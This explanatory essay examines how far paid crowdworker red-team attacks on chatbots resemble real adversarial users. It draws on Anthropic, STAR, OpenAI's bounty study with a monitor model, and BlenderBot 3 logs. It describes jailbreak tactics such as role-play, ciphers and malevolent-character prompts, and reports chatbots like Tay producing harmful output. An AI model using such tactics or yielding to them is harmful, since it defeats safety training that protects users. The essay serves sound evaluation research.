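# How well attacks written by paid crowdworkers represent real adversarial users of chatbots

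## Paid attackers, real attackers and what it means to represent them

Companies usually test chatbots before release by attacking them. They give some of this work to crowdworkers, people recruited through online labour platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid for small tasks, who try to talk the chatbot into saying something it should not. The developer uses the conversations to train the chatbot to resist the attacks that worked, and often also treats the results as a sign of how well it will resist attacks after release. Both uses assume that paid attacks resemble those of real adversarial users, who attack deployed systems for their own reasons.

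A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. With only that training, it will continue a string of insults as readily as a business letter. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good and bad replies until it refuses certain requests. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model may learn to refuse a particular wording without learning what is wrong with the request. The same request may then get through in the past tense, in another language, in code or inside a role-play. A jailbreak is an input that someone writes to get past safety training in this way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds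 of harmful request in every system it had tested. For some models, though, its experts needed more and more time to find them.

Red teaming means attacking a system in order to improve it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to military war games, where a red team plays the enemy and looks for weaknesses in a plan. Computer security specialists adopted the idea for simulated break-ins, and AI developers adopted it from them.

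Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016, was an early demonstration of what hostile users can do. Users deliberately provoked it, it began to post offensive messages, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) later used the term "Instigator (Tay) effect" for failures in which the chatbot itself produces the harmful content.

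Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) also cited Tay in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, where they argued that a model that has to withstand hostile users needs training data written with hostile intent. They paid crowdworkers to attack a classifier, a program that sorts messages into safe and offensive. The crowdworkers tried to write messages that they found offensive but the classifier would label as safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on these messages and repeated the process. For comparison, they also asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages with no classifier to beat. In samples of 100 messages from each set, none of the attacks contained profanity, compared with 13% of the comparison messages, and 23% of the attacks used negation, compared with 12% of the comparison messages. What crowdworkers write therefore depends on whether they have to get past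 a classifier, even when the rest of the instructions stay the same.

Other projects soon had people attack chatbots instead of classifiers. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), crowdworkers chatted with a bot and tried to goad it into unsafe replies. Google's instructions in *LaMDA* (2022) gave people five to ten exchanges to provoke its chatbot. Anthropic released 38,961 attacks by paid workers with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022).

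Projects like these produce paid collections, which are records of attacks that people wrote for money. Some real attacks are recorded in deployment logs, the records of conversations between a publicly available chatbot and its users, where they are mixed in with ordinary requests. Others circulate in jailbreak communities, the forums, chat servers and websites where people share jailbreaks and improve on one another's. Developers keep most logs private, and Kaur knows of no large public corpus of real adversarial traffic, so anyone comparing paid attacks with real ones has to work from partial records.

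### Goals, tactics and success rates

Suppose a bookshop's chatbot must never give away the ending of a detective novel, and a customer's goal is to find out who did it. The customer might ask outright, pretend to be a proofreader who has already read the last chapter, or ask the chatbot to play the detective naming the culprit. The pretence and the role-play are tactics, and either would work just as well for a different goal.

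Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formalize the same distinction in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The goal is a base prompt *P*, the tactic is a transformation *τ*, and the chatbot receives *τ(P)*. When an attacker asks outright, *τ* leaves *P* unchanged. Two groups of attackers can share goals but use different tactics, or the reverse, so calling their attacks "similar" is incomplete without specifying whether that refers to goals, tactics or both.

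Attacks are usually summarized by their success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the unwanted output. Chouldechova and colleagues show that this rate depends on much besides the model under attack, including the number of tries. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, someone who sends it 392 times has a 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, chance of succeeding at least once. They tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, using 160 supposedly harmful requests and no attack tactic. With 50 tries per request, at a setting that makes the model's replies more random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Earlier researchers had reported 31% on a single try. A stubborn user can keep trying all evening, whereas a crowdworker has a task to finish, and their success rates may differ for that reason alone.

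The judge is another ingredient. Call the true success rate *α*. A judge, human or machine, recognises some share of the real successes (the true positive rate, TPR) and wrongly counts some share of the failures (the false positive rate, FPR). The expected attack success rate is then

TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*).

In one of the paper's examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Its estimates are still 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. A judge's estimates for paid and real attacks could be skewed differently in the same way if the two kinds of attack differ in style.

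### Three senses of "represent"

A paid collection can represent real attacks in three ways. It can contain the same kinds of attack. Coverage measures this as the share of real attacks whose tactic also appears in the paid collection. It can also contain those kinds in the same proportions. And its attacks can be as hard for the defence to stop as the real ones. A collection can easily do one of these without another. For example, suppose that attackers of some chatbot use only two tactics, role-play and messages in cipher.

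| | Role-play | Cipher | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the tactic works | 2% | 50% | |
| Share of real attacks | 90% | 10% | 6.8% |
| Share of paid attacks | 99% | 1% | 2.5% |

Coverage is perfect here because both tactics appear in the paid collection, but the proportions are wrong, and a developer who relied on the paid attacks would underestimate the real success rate by a factor of nearly three. If the crowdworkers had never thought of ciphers, coverage would still be 90%, but the collection would lack the tactic behind almost three-quarters of the successful attacks. Even if the proportions were correct, the paid attacks could be less effective than the real ones. If a jailbreak community had polished its role-plays until they worked 20% of the time, the real success rate would be 23%, while the estimate from the paid collection would still be 6.8%.

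*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates varied more than a hundredfold. Two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for them below an estimated $14,000. Crowdworkers do not have that kind of budget, but some real attackers may.

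### Which use needs which sense

To estimate how often a system will fail in public, a developer needs test attacks that match real ones in both mix and difficulty. If the mix is wrong, adding more prompts of the same mix does not correct it. Kaur calculates that zero failures in 520 independent test prompts puts the failure rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence, but only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test. For any other mix, the result gives no upper limit without a further assumption, because the failures may all come from kinds of prompts that the test rarely included but users send constantly. Kaur also found that two public sets of attack prompts were very different from 9,089 real user queries, but those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how far the sets are from real attacks.

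Better evidence on proportions comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a representative sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They compared this method with the company's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of messages from real users that had made earlier models misbehave. They used both to predict whether given kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common after release. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from the representative sample got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts and about 50% expected from guessing.

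The losing prompts in that comparison came from real users, but they predicted poorly because they had been selected for being hard. Paid collections also favour hard attacks by design, and their prompts do not come from real users. The result is limited, since it concerns misbehaviour across all ChatGPT traffic, most of which involves no attack, and for one of the models, GPT-5.4, assuming that no rate would change did about as well overall as the simulation. But nothing in it suggests that a set of deliberate attacks, whoever wrote them, can substitute for a sample of traffic.

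When the goal is to find weaknesses, coverage matters more than representativeness. One confirmed successful attack proves that a weakness exists, however unusual the tactic, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this "existence proof" red teaming from most of their criticism. A representative sample is worse for finding rare failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations will probably not include a disaster that happens once in 10 million, so they want stress tests to continue. But finding no failures is only weak evidence that none exist. If a model fails on one prompt in a thousand, a test of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of finding no failures.

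The training data for a defence needs to cover a wide range of attacks and include difficult ones. The 2019 experiment with the offensive-language classifier gives a rough idea of how much difficulty matters. Dinan and colleagues trained one version on 2,400 messages that crowdworkers had written to beat a classifier and another on 2,400 ordinary offensive messages. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flagged messages that were offensive. On held-out attacks, the first version scored 67.6 and the second 41.8. On ordinary offensive messages, the first scored 83.7 and the second 88.0. The proportions of different attacks in the training data therefore matter too, because a defence trained mostly on clever attacks can get slightly worse at catching plain ones. The held-out attacks came from the same collection as the training data,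 so the experiment does not show how either version would have performed against real users.

### How practitioners make and reuse attack datasets

Interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues suggest that the people who build these datasets mostly aim for something other than the three senses of representation. The researchers spoke to 22 practitioners, of whom 12 had created red-teaming datasets and 10 had reused existing ones. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the study is better evidence of academic practice than of practice at large developers.

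Twenty of the 22 saw red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. The other two treated it as detecting bad content. The 20 often mentioned coverage, by which they meant coverage of "the whole space of possible queries", as one put it. A dataset can do well by that standard with prompts that no user would ever type. Nineteen worked only on single-message attacks, although some granted that a longer conversation can hide an attacker's intention better.

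Those who reused datasets also inherited earlier decisions about what counts as harm. One practitioner scored attacks with a classifier from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue project, which collected data from crowdworkers in 2020, so those crowdworkers influenced which later attacks counted as successes. Others complained of repetition. BeaverTails, a popular set of harmful questions, lists more than 100 harmful actions, but according to one interviewee most of the sentences reword the same few. Such repetition makes a dataset less informative. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of 25 and results within a family have a modest correlation of 0.1, a test provides only about 29% of the information its size implies.

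Four interviewees had built datasets from people's actual exchanges with chatbots, but two of them had organised the exchanges themselves, as contests or test sessions. The other two worked with unprompted behaviour. One had gathered posts from an online forum whose members discussed how to "tame" a chatbot. The other had used automatic safety tools to pick the attacks out of recorded conversations, so the dataset missed any attack those tools failed to recognise.

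The practitioners disagreed on whether such data could be representative. The one who had filtered recorded conversations thought so, because the dataset had samples from every category in a published taxonomy of risks. Covering every kind of harm, however, does not show that the tactics or proportions match those of real attacks. Another practitioner had helped run jailbreaking competitions and would not call the data representative, even though a single competition produced more than two million chats. This interviewee said that new exploits keep appearing and that real attacks are "kind of a moving target".

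## How task design and pay shape paid attacks

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to attack its chatbots. Ganguli and colleagues published the resulting 38,961 attacks, along with the instructions, the pay rates and a list of shortcomings. Readers can therefore examine how each step of the job, from recruitment to payment, may have affected what people wrote.

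### Recruitment

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 307 of the workers on Mechanical Turk and the other 17 on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, none was aged 18 to 24, and about two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share. The researchers collected the attacks anonymously, so they could not check whether any of this affected what the workers wrote.

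In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested one aspect of workers' background, whether they belonged to the group their attacks targeted. In January 2024, 225 paid workers attacked a chatbot for Google DeepMind. Some of their assignments were to make it produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, such as Black women. The researchers planned for half of these attacks to come from members of the group and half from other workers. They thought members would know the common tropes better and might therefore write attacks closer to those of real malicious users. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and other workers in 29%, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups may still have used different tactics, which success rates don't measure.

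### Instructions and the choice of topic

Anthropic told its workers to get the chatbot to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". It gave them a short list of example topics and left the rest to their creativity. They had to avoid obvious profanity, keep to one topic per conversation, and write a short description of their plan before starting. They could avoid any topic they found upsetting. Anthropic also often invited workers to stop attacking and switch to a task where they asked the chatbot for help, according to a companion paper on how the company trained the chatbots, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022).

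Anthropic had reviewers label a random sample of 1,000 attacks by the attacker's goal. The five most common labels were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were less common. Workers' freedom to avoid upsetting topics may partly explain this, as may the wording of the task, because "obnoxious" and "offensive" suggest insults more readily than terrorism. The labels don't show how many different tactics the workers used.

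Some goals never appeared in the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues found no requests for malicious software, although Anthropic had trained its models partly on computer code and a hostile user might well ask such a model for it. They could have mentioned code in the instructions but had kept them vague to encourage creativity. With vague instructions, workers who don't think of a chatbot as something that writes programs won't ask it for malicious ones.

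The paid collection also contained no attacks that asked the chatbot to play a malevolent character. Anthropic's own staff found this tactic when they attacked the models informally, and it produced harmful replies even from a version that Anthropic had specially trained to be harmless. The staff were not working to a set format and presumably knew the models well, so the comparison does not show which feature of the paid task explains the tactic's absence.

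One possible explanation is that most of the paid attacks were on models with weak defences, so workers had little reason to invent a character when they could get an insult by asking for it. Anthropic assigned workers at random to four types of model without telling them which they had. Two of these were a plain language model and the same model with 14 sample conversations showing good behaviour. Neither had learned from earlier attacks, and Ganguli and colleagues found the second no harder to attack than the first. Together they received 70% of all the attacks. The largest model with sample conversations alone received 46%, because Anthropic wanted those attacks as training data. The models that Anthropic had trained to be harmless, including the one that staff had successfully attacked with role-play, received only 20%. The remaining 10% went to a system that wrote 16 replies and showed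 workers only the two that scored as least harmful.

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* introduced the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection, which gives some support to the idea that the target model influences which tactics attackers choose. The attackers produced 5,784 conversations and had to keep the chat natural. Most of their offensive messages were hate speech, personal attacks or other offensive remarks without profanity. In 42% of the conversations, the worker sent at least three offensive messages or inappropriate questions.

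Sending offensive messages was a sensible way to attack the bots of 2020, which often copied what they had just read and tended to agree with people. An offensive message drew an offensive reply about a third of the time, compared with 12.9% for a harmless-looking one. Workers labelled each reply as safe or unsafe before they continued, so they could see what was working. Different attacks would have worked on a bot that did not imitate its users, and the same workers might then have written those instead. The collected attacks therefore reflect the weaknesses of those bots as well as the habits of the workers.

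### Assigning the attacks

Instead of giving open instructions, researchers can tell each worker what to attack. Google took a small step in this direction for *LaMDA*. Crowdworkers held some conversations normally, steered others towards sensitive topics and attacked the chatbot outright in the rest.

STAR went much further. For each conversation, a program filled in a template with up to five settings:

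- which rule of the chatbot's content policy to break
- how hostile to be (low, medium or high)
- what to pretend to be using the chatbot for, such as finding information or entertainment
- a topic, which the worker could choose freely but had to fix before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target

The 225 attackers produced 8,360 conversations in this way. The attacks were spread fairly evenly across the demographic groups, except for a few for which the researchers could not recruit enough people.

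To compare STAR with earlier work, Weidinger and colleagues randomly sampled up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources: STAR, Anthropic's collection, a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, and conversations in which real users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. They grouped these into 20 clusters by similarity of meaning and labelled the clusters by hand.

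In STAR, the three largest clusters were gender and race bias, racism, and medical topics, which together held 56% of the conversations. In Anthropic's collection, the three largest were requests for help with malicious acts, creative writing with sexual content, and crime, which held 52%. (This ranking does not match the reviewers' labels above, which came from a smaller sample covering two models and allowed two labels per conversation.) By this rough measure, STAR's attacks were as concentrated as Anthropic's, but the STAR team had asked for most of that concentration. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open instructions do not produce broader coverage than detailed ones, though they acknowledge that they did not run a controlled comparison. The counts are consistent with their conclusion but are weak evidence for it, because the collections came from different years and involved different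 chatbots. The sorting method may also have picked up the chatbots' styles of reply as well as the subject matter.

The flagged conversations had a quite different mix of topics. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of them, against 0.5% of Anthropic's sample and 1.3% of STAR's. Another 13% fell into a cluster about software and image analysis, which contained one of Anthropic's 3,767 conversations and none of STAR's 3,976. People flag a chatbot for many reasons, and much of this was probably ordinary use that went wrong, so these figures are weak evidence about real attacks. But they suggest that the missing attacks on code were part of a larger gap. STAR's detailed instructions did not close that gap, since the STAR team had not asked for code either.

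STAR also leaves the tactic almost entirely to the worker. At the highest level of hostility, the instructions suggest begging, threatening, persuading or tricking the chatbot, but the worker has to come up with the trick. Assigning rules and groups spreads out the goals, but the study did not examine whether it also brings in more tactics.

A project could add tactics to the template, but every new setting multiplies the number of combinations. STAR used 15 demographic labels (four for race, three for gender and eight that combined the two). With two rules and three levels of hostility, these labels already make 90 combinations, and 50 conversations for each would total 4,500, more than half the whole collection. Weidinger and colleagues also think people can keep only so many instructions in mind, and that experts may do worse when an assignment stops them from following their own ideas.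 A template can also list only tactics its designers already know. If Anthropic had used a template in 2021, its staff would have had to discover role-play before they could include it.

### Conversation length and feedback

Anthropic asked workers for four exchanges per conversation but did not enforce the number, and most conversations had between one and four. Conversations in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue ran to 14 messages, seven from each side. STAR encouraged its workers to continue for 10 to 15 turns but let them decide when to stop, and they averaged 16.4. Anthropic's format is too short for a user who starts innocently and works up to the real request over an hour.

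Anthropic's workers had one advantage over most real users because they saw two replies to each message and picked the more harmful one to continue the conversation. If each reply independently had a 10% chance of being harmful, a user who saw one reply per message would have a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of getting at least one harmful reply over four exchanges. A worker who saw two replies per message would have a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸).

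Anthropic chose this design because it doubled the workers' opportunities to catch bad behaviour and because it needed the choices for training. It used thousands of such pairs to train a separate model to score replies by how harmful they were, then trained the chatbot to write replies that scored well. Bai and colleagues point out that the design also makes conversations get steadily worse as they go on, which they wanted so that they could explore bad behaviour thoroughly. As a result, later messages in a conversation often respond to a chatbot that has already misbehaved, a situation that users of the public version would encounter less often.

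### Deciding whether an attack worked

At the end of each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). By their own account, workers succeeded about 35% of the time. To check these ratings, Anthropic had three other people rate each conversation in the sample of 1,000. It then calculated Fleiss's kappa, a measure of how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

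κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement between raters and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the attacker and the three reviewers together, kappa was only 0.32.

The rating scale partly explains that figure, since Fleiss's kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 0 and 4. When Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) and failure, kappa rose to 0.49, and without the attacker's own rating it reached 0.55. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters agree about 75% of the time. The success rate therefore depends a good deal on who does the rating.

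Raters lacked the expertise to judge some attacks. A worker who asks how to make a bomb and gets a confident answer may record a success, but neither the worker nor a reviewer can tell whether the answer is dangerous or nonsense without some knowledge of explosives. Anthropic did not know which of its workers had the expertise to judge such answers.

STAR put more effort into judging. Two people rated each conversation and explained their reasons. If their ratings were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. For attacks on a demographic group, the raters normally belonged to that group, but STAR also tried raters from outside it. Members said that the chatbot had broken the rule on hate speech in 50% of conversations, and outsiders said so in 41%. Agreement was still moderate, at 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related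 measure.

According to the raters' explanations, some of their disagreement was about whether a story containing harmful stereotypes promotes them, and whether to blame a chatbot that behaved well at first but gave in later. Some raters thought the attacker was at fault for tricking it. Fiction, role-play and slow persuasion produce these situations, while a plain request for an insult is easier to judge. Success rates for the cleverer tactics are therefore likely to be less reliable than those for the crude ones.

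### Piece rates

On Mechanical Turk, Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Workers could complete at least two sets an hour and so earn at least $15 to $19, when California's minimum wage was $15. At two sets an hour, a worker had six minutes per conversation to write a plan, exchange about four messages, compare two replies each time and rate the result. At these rates, the whole collection would have cost between $58,000 and $74,000, which fits Anthropic's statement that it spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers.

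Under this arrangement, a worker's hourly earnings are the price of a set multiplied by the number of sets completed in an hour, regardless of the quality of the attacks. A worker who spends an extra ten minutes working out a subtle approach gives up $2.50 to $3.17, and one who finds a way to work twice as fast earns $30 to $38 an hour.

Bai and colleagues mention frequent bonuses for the Mechanical Turk workers who ran into technical problems, which would make up for lost time. The documentation of Anthropic's attack collection lists only the basic pay rates, with no bonus for a successful attack or a new one.

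Ganguli and colleagues describe how some workers wrote attacks faster by using a template that asked for an insult that was aimed at a given target and started with a given letter. With 20 targets and 26 letters, a worker can produce 520 messages with almost no thought. These messages make the collection larger by 520 but add at most one tactic. Kaur's calculation for families of similar prompts implies that they also add little information about the chatbot.

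Ganguli and colleagues attribute the template attacks to the pay system, arguing that Mechanical Turk workers have an incentive to complete as many tasks as possible in the time they have. This is a plausible inference, but they did not report how many attacks used templates, or whether the Upwork freelancers, who received $20 an hour, used them less. Every published attack is labeled by platform, so someone could check. The comparison would not be very reliable, because there were only 17 freelancers and people who choose hourly work may already differ from other crowdworkers. There is also some evidence that money was not the only motive, since workers generally enjoyed the task and many felt that they were helping to make AI less harmful.

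Before the project began, Anthropic interviewed people who had managed content moderation at large technology companies. They recommended paying for time rather than by the piece, because quotas put extra stress on people who already have to deal with disturbing material. Anthropic followed the advice for the reviewers, all of whom came from Upwork, and paid them at least $20 an hour. It continued to pay the attackers on Mechanical Turk by the piece.

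### A few people write most of the attacks

Workers could do as many sets as they liked. About 50 people, or 15% of the total, wrote about 80% of Anthropic's attacks, an average of more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 for everyone else. If one of the 50 had a favourite trick, it could appear in the collection hundreds of times, far more often than a better idea from an occasional worker.

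This concentration mainly distorts proportions, because how common a tactic is in the collection depends heavily on what a few dozen people preferred. Coverage suffers less, because a single example is enough to include a tactic, although 324 workers contribute fewer ideas if most of them leave early. The concentration did not harm Anthropic's main purpose, which was to compare its models. Ganguli and colleagues repeated the analysis accounting for how effective each worker was, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

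Piece rates may encourage this kind of concentration, since they reward people who have settled into a routine. But it can also occur without them, because any task that people can repeat as often as they like will attract a few enthusiasts, whatever it pays.

Bot-Adversarial Dialogue warns against using its data to rank the bots, because the crowdworkers' skill changed during collection. A bot that they attacked late may look weaker than it was because they had more practice by then.

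### Hourly pay

Bai and colleagues describe two select groups of Anthropic crowdworkers, similar in size, one paid piece rates on Mechanical Turk and the other paid hourly on another platform. The Mechanical Turk group produced 80–85% of the weekly data in which workers compared two replies, or roughly four to six times as much per person as the hourly group. The researchers say that the piece rates encouraged quicker conversations, though part of the gap may be due to longer working hours. The figures cover requests for help as well as attacks, and they measure only quantity. Faster work could in principle be just as varied.

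STAR paid workers for their time, explicitly so that they would have "no incentive to rush". They spent 1,614 hours on 8,360 attacks, or 11.6 minutes per attack, about twice as long as Anthropic's workers took. But STAR also asked for longer conversations, gave more complicated instructions and tested a newer chatbot, so its attacks would probably have taken longer than Anthropic's even if everyone had been paid per attack.

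Google's researchers suspected a similar effect of pay when they had crowdworkers write replies to compare with those of its chatbot, LaMDA. They thought limited financial incentives had made the human replies less interesting, but they did not test this by offering more money.

### Bounties

An AI developer can also pay for results. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI paid attackers bounties on top of their base pay. OpenAI trains its models to put the company's own instructions first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's, and finally any text returned by tools such as a search engine. The attackers tried to make the model break this order, for example by getting it to reveal a PIN it had been told to keep secret.

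OpenAI used 127 remote workers in the United States, whose education ranged from a high school diploma to a PhD. They attacked three systems: GPT-5 Mini, a version of it with extra training in the order of priority, and the retrained version with a monitor. The monitor was a second copy of the model that checked each reply, and an attack counted as a failure if the monitor detected a violation. There were 19 types of task, and each worker took on ten combinations of system and task type without repeating a task type.

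For every worker assigned to a combination, OpenAI added $30 to a pot, and the people who succeeded shared the money. Most combinations had 17 workers, which made a pot of $510. If *n* workers are assigned and *k* of them succeed, an equal split gives each winner

30*n* / *k* dollars.

Since *k*/*n* is the success rate, each winner receives $30 divided by the success rate. A combination that half the workers can beat pays each winner $60, and one that only one worker in 17 can beat pays $510. OpenAI did not need to know in advance which combinations were hard, because the payment rises as fewer workers succeed. As long as somebody wins, the total cost stays at $30 per worker.

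The table shows the results, with the average prize that these success rates imply for a group of 17.

| System | Success rate | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Implied prize per winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% | $83 |
| Retrained version | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% | $256 |
| Retrained version with monitor | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% | $423 |

The fall in the success rate from 36.2% to 11.7% and then to 7.1% is good evidence about the defences, because the bounty scheme was the same for all three systems. A computer program also checked whether each reply had broken the instruction, so disagreements between human raters could not affect the result. But automatic checking meant using rather artificial goals, because a program can easily detect a leaked PIN or a forbidden word but would have trouble detecting bullying or bad medical advice.

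The effect of the bounties is harder to determine because OpenAI had no comparison group on base pay alone. Workers tried many more times than Anthropic's four exchanges would have allowed, and they made more attempts on the retrained versions than on the original. Both patterns are consistent with the bounties motivating them, but a worker who has already succeeded has no reason to continue, so harder systems would attract more attempts even without a bounty.

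None of these projects isolates the effect of pay. To do that, a developer would have to give all workers the same instructions and target model, randomly assign them a piece rate, an hourly wage or a bounty, and count the different tactics each group produces for the same money. For now, the link between piece rates and repetitive attacks rests on arithmetic, on the template attacks that Ganguli and colleagues noticed, and on comparisons in which other things also changed. This evidence makes the link likely but doesn't show how large the effect is.

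The bounty was also meant to stop workers from helping each other. A lone winner who shared the method with one colleague would see the prize drop from $510 to $255. Guo and colleagues wanted to prevent sharing because it would exaggerate what individuals can do. That makes sense for their measurement, but many real attackers use other people's work, such as jailbreaks copied from a forum, and a test that rewards secrecy will underestimate what they can achieve.

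This kind of bounty also doesn't reward originality. If six workers succeed with the same trick, all six get a share of the money, and a seventh who succeeds with a new trick gets no more than they do. A developer who wants coverage would do better to pay extra for tactics not yet in the collection. In 2015, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost proposed incentives that reward people for discovering important weaknesses in a model. Weidinger and colleagues, who cite the proposal, wrote that nobody had applied it to human attacks on generative AI as of 2024.

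## What real adversarial users do, and what the records miss

Paying crowdworkers for new tactics helps most if real attackers use those tactics too, so a developer needs some idea of what real attackers do. Real attackers act without being asked, and their reasons vary widely. Some are bored or angry and abuse the chatbot. Some want to find its limits. Others want something specific that it refuses to write, most often erotica. A smaller group writes and shares jailbreaks as a hobby. Criminals and state agencies want help with fraud, hacking, propaganda or spying. One person can belong to several of these groups, and no public record covers all the groups.

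### Bored and hostile users

In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot for open-ended conversation, on a public website for adults in the United States. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyses 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months, all from users who had agreed to share them. It classes a conversation as adversarial if the system's safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which was true of 60,128 conversations, or 26%.

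Crowdworkers then judged a sample of the messages. They rated 23.0% of people's messages in the adversarial conversations as inappropriate, compared with 4.8% in the rest. For the bot's messages, the rates were 2.4% and 0.59%, respectively.

Xu and colleagues call the 5% threshold "relatively arbitrary", but it strongly affects which conversations count as adversarial. The average conversation had about 23 messages, counting both sides. At 5%, one flagged message is enough in a conversation of fewer than 20 messages, but a longer one needs at least two. At 1%, one is enough in any conversation of fewer than 100. The researchers also reported results for the lower thresholds.

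| Threshold | Adversarial conversations | Share of all conversations | Inappropriate human messages in them | Inappropriate human messages elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60,128 | 26% | 23.0% | 4.8% |
| 2% | 94,513 | 42% | 17.9% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 106,908 | 47% | 16.2% | 2.6% |

Depending on the threshold, between a quarter and almost half of these conversations were adversarial. Multiplying these rates by the number of messages in each group suggests that about a third of all inappropriate human messages fell outside the adversarial conversations at the 5% threshold, and about 8% did at the 1% threshold. Comparing paid attacks with the 5% group therefore leaves out people who made a single attack in a long, otherwise ordinary chat. The 1% group includes them, but it is a less pure sample because it also includes people who swore once.

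Meta trained the classifier partly on crowdworkers' messages, including the attacks from the 2019 classifier experiment and from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, so it was probably best at recognising real users who attacked the way crowdworkers do. A comparison that relied on its flags would make real users and crowdworkers look more alike than they are.

Hostile users also tend to misbehave repeatedly. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways of keeping trolls' messages out of a chatbot's training data. Methods that considered everything a user had written generally did better than methods that judged each message separately, which the researchers attribute to trolls being repeat offenders. Most of the trolls were simulated and designed to misbehave repeatedly. The evidence about real people comes from a smaller check on 81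 BlenderBot 3 conversations, which had similar results.

Much of this hostility starts partway through a conversation. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examined 777,453 English conversations held in 2023 on a site where people try out and compare chatbots. Jailbreak attempts were concentrated in the first message, while insults and threats built up as the conversation went on. Users were also more likely to turn hostile just after the chatbot apologised, perhaps because apologies tend to follow mistakes.

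Paid tasks rarely reproduce this kind of anger. A crowdworker sets out to attack from the first message and doesn't care whether the chatbot gets a spreadsheet formula right. But a user who calls a chatbot useless may not be trying to make it do anything. Counting all abuse as attacks would exaggerate how many people are trying to break the system and make the average attack look cruder than it is.

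### People testing the limits

Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a female college student, became popular across the country in early 2021. Its users posted screenshots of their conversations in a fan forum. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) turned 609 of these into *RICoTA*, a dataset for testing whether language models can recognise what a user is up to. Three Korean speakers had labelled each conversation by the user's purpose:

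| Purpose | Screenshots |
|---|---|
| No test, just casual conversation | 300 |
| Testing the technology | 109 |
| Seeing how it reacts to social issues | 70 |
| "Taming" it, or treating it as a dating game | 59 |
| Hate speech or harassment | 51 |
| Getting private information out of it | 20 |

The labellers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.60), probably because they had to guess people's intentions from a screenshot. Taken at face value, their labels mean about half the users were testing something, and the most common kind of test was technical curiosity. But people choose what to post, and a funny or shocking exchange is more likely to end up in a forum than a dull failure. A screenshot also doesn't show how many attempts came before it. The collection is therefore better evidence of the variety of things people try with a companion chatbot than of how often or how persistently they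 try them.

Interviews reveal more about motives. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The interviewees included research scientists, an artist, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems to test their security) and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, and some also hoped to make the technology safer. They worked by hand, mostly by trial and error, and borrowed freely from one another. The interviewers identified 12 strategies and 35 more specific techniques from their accounts.

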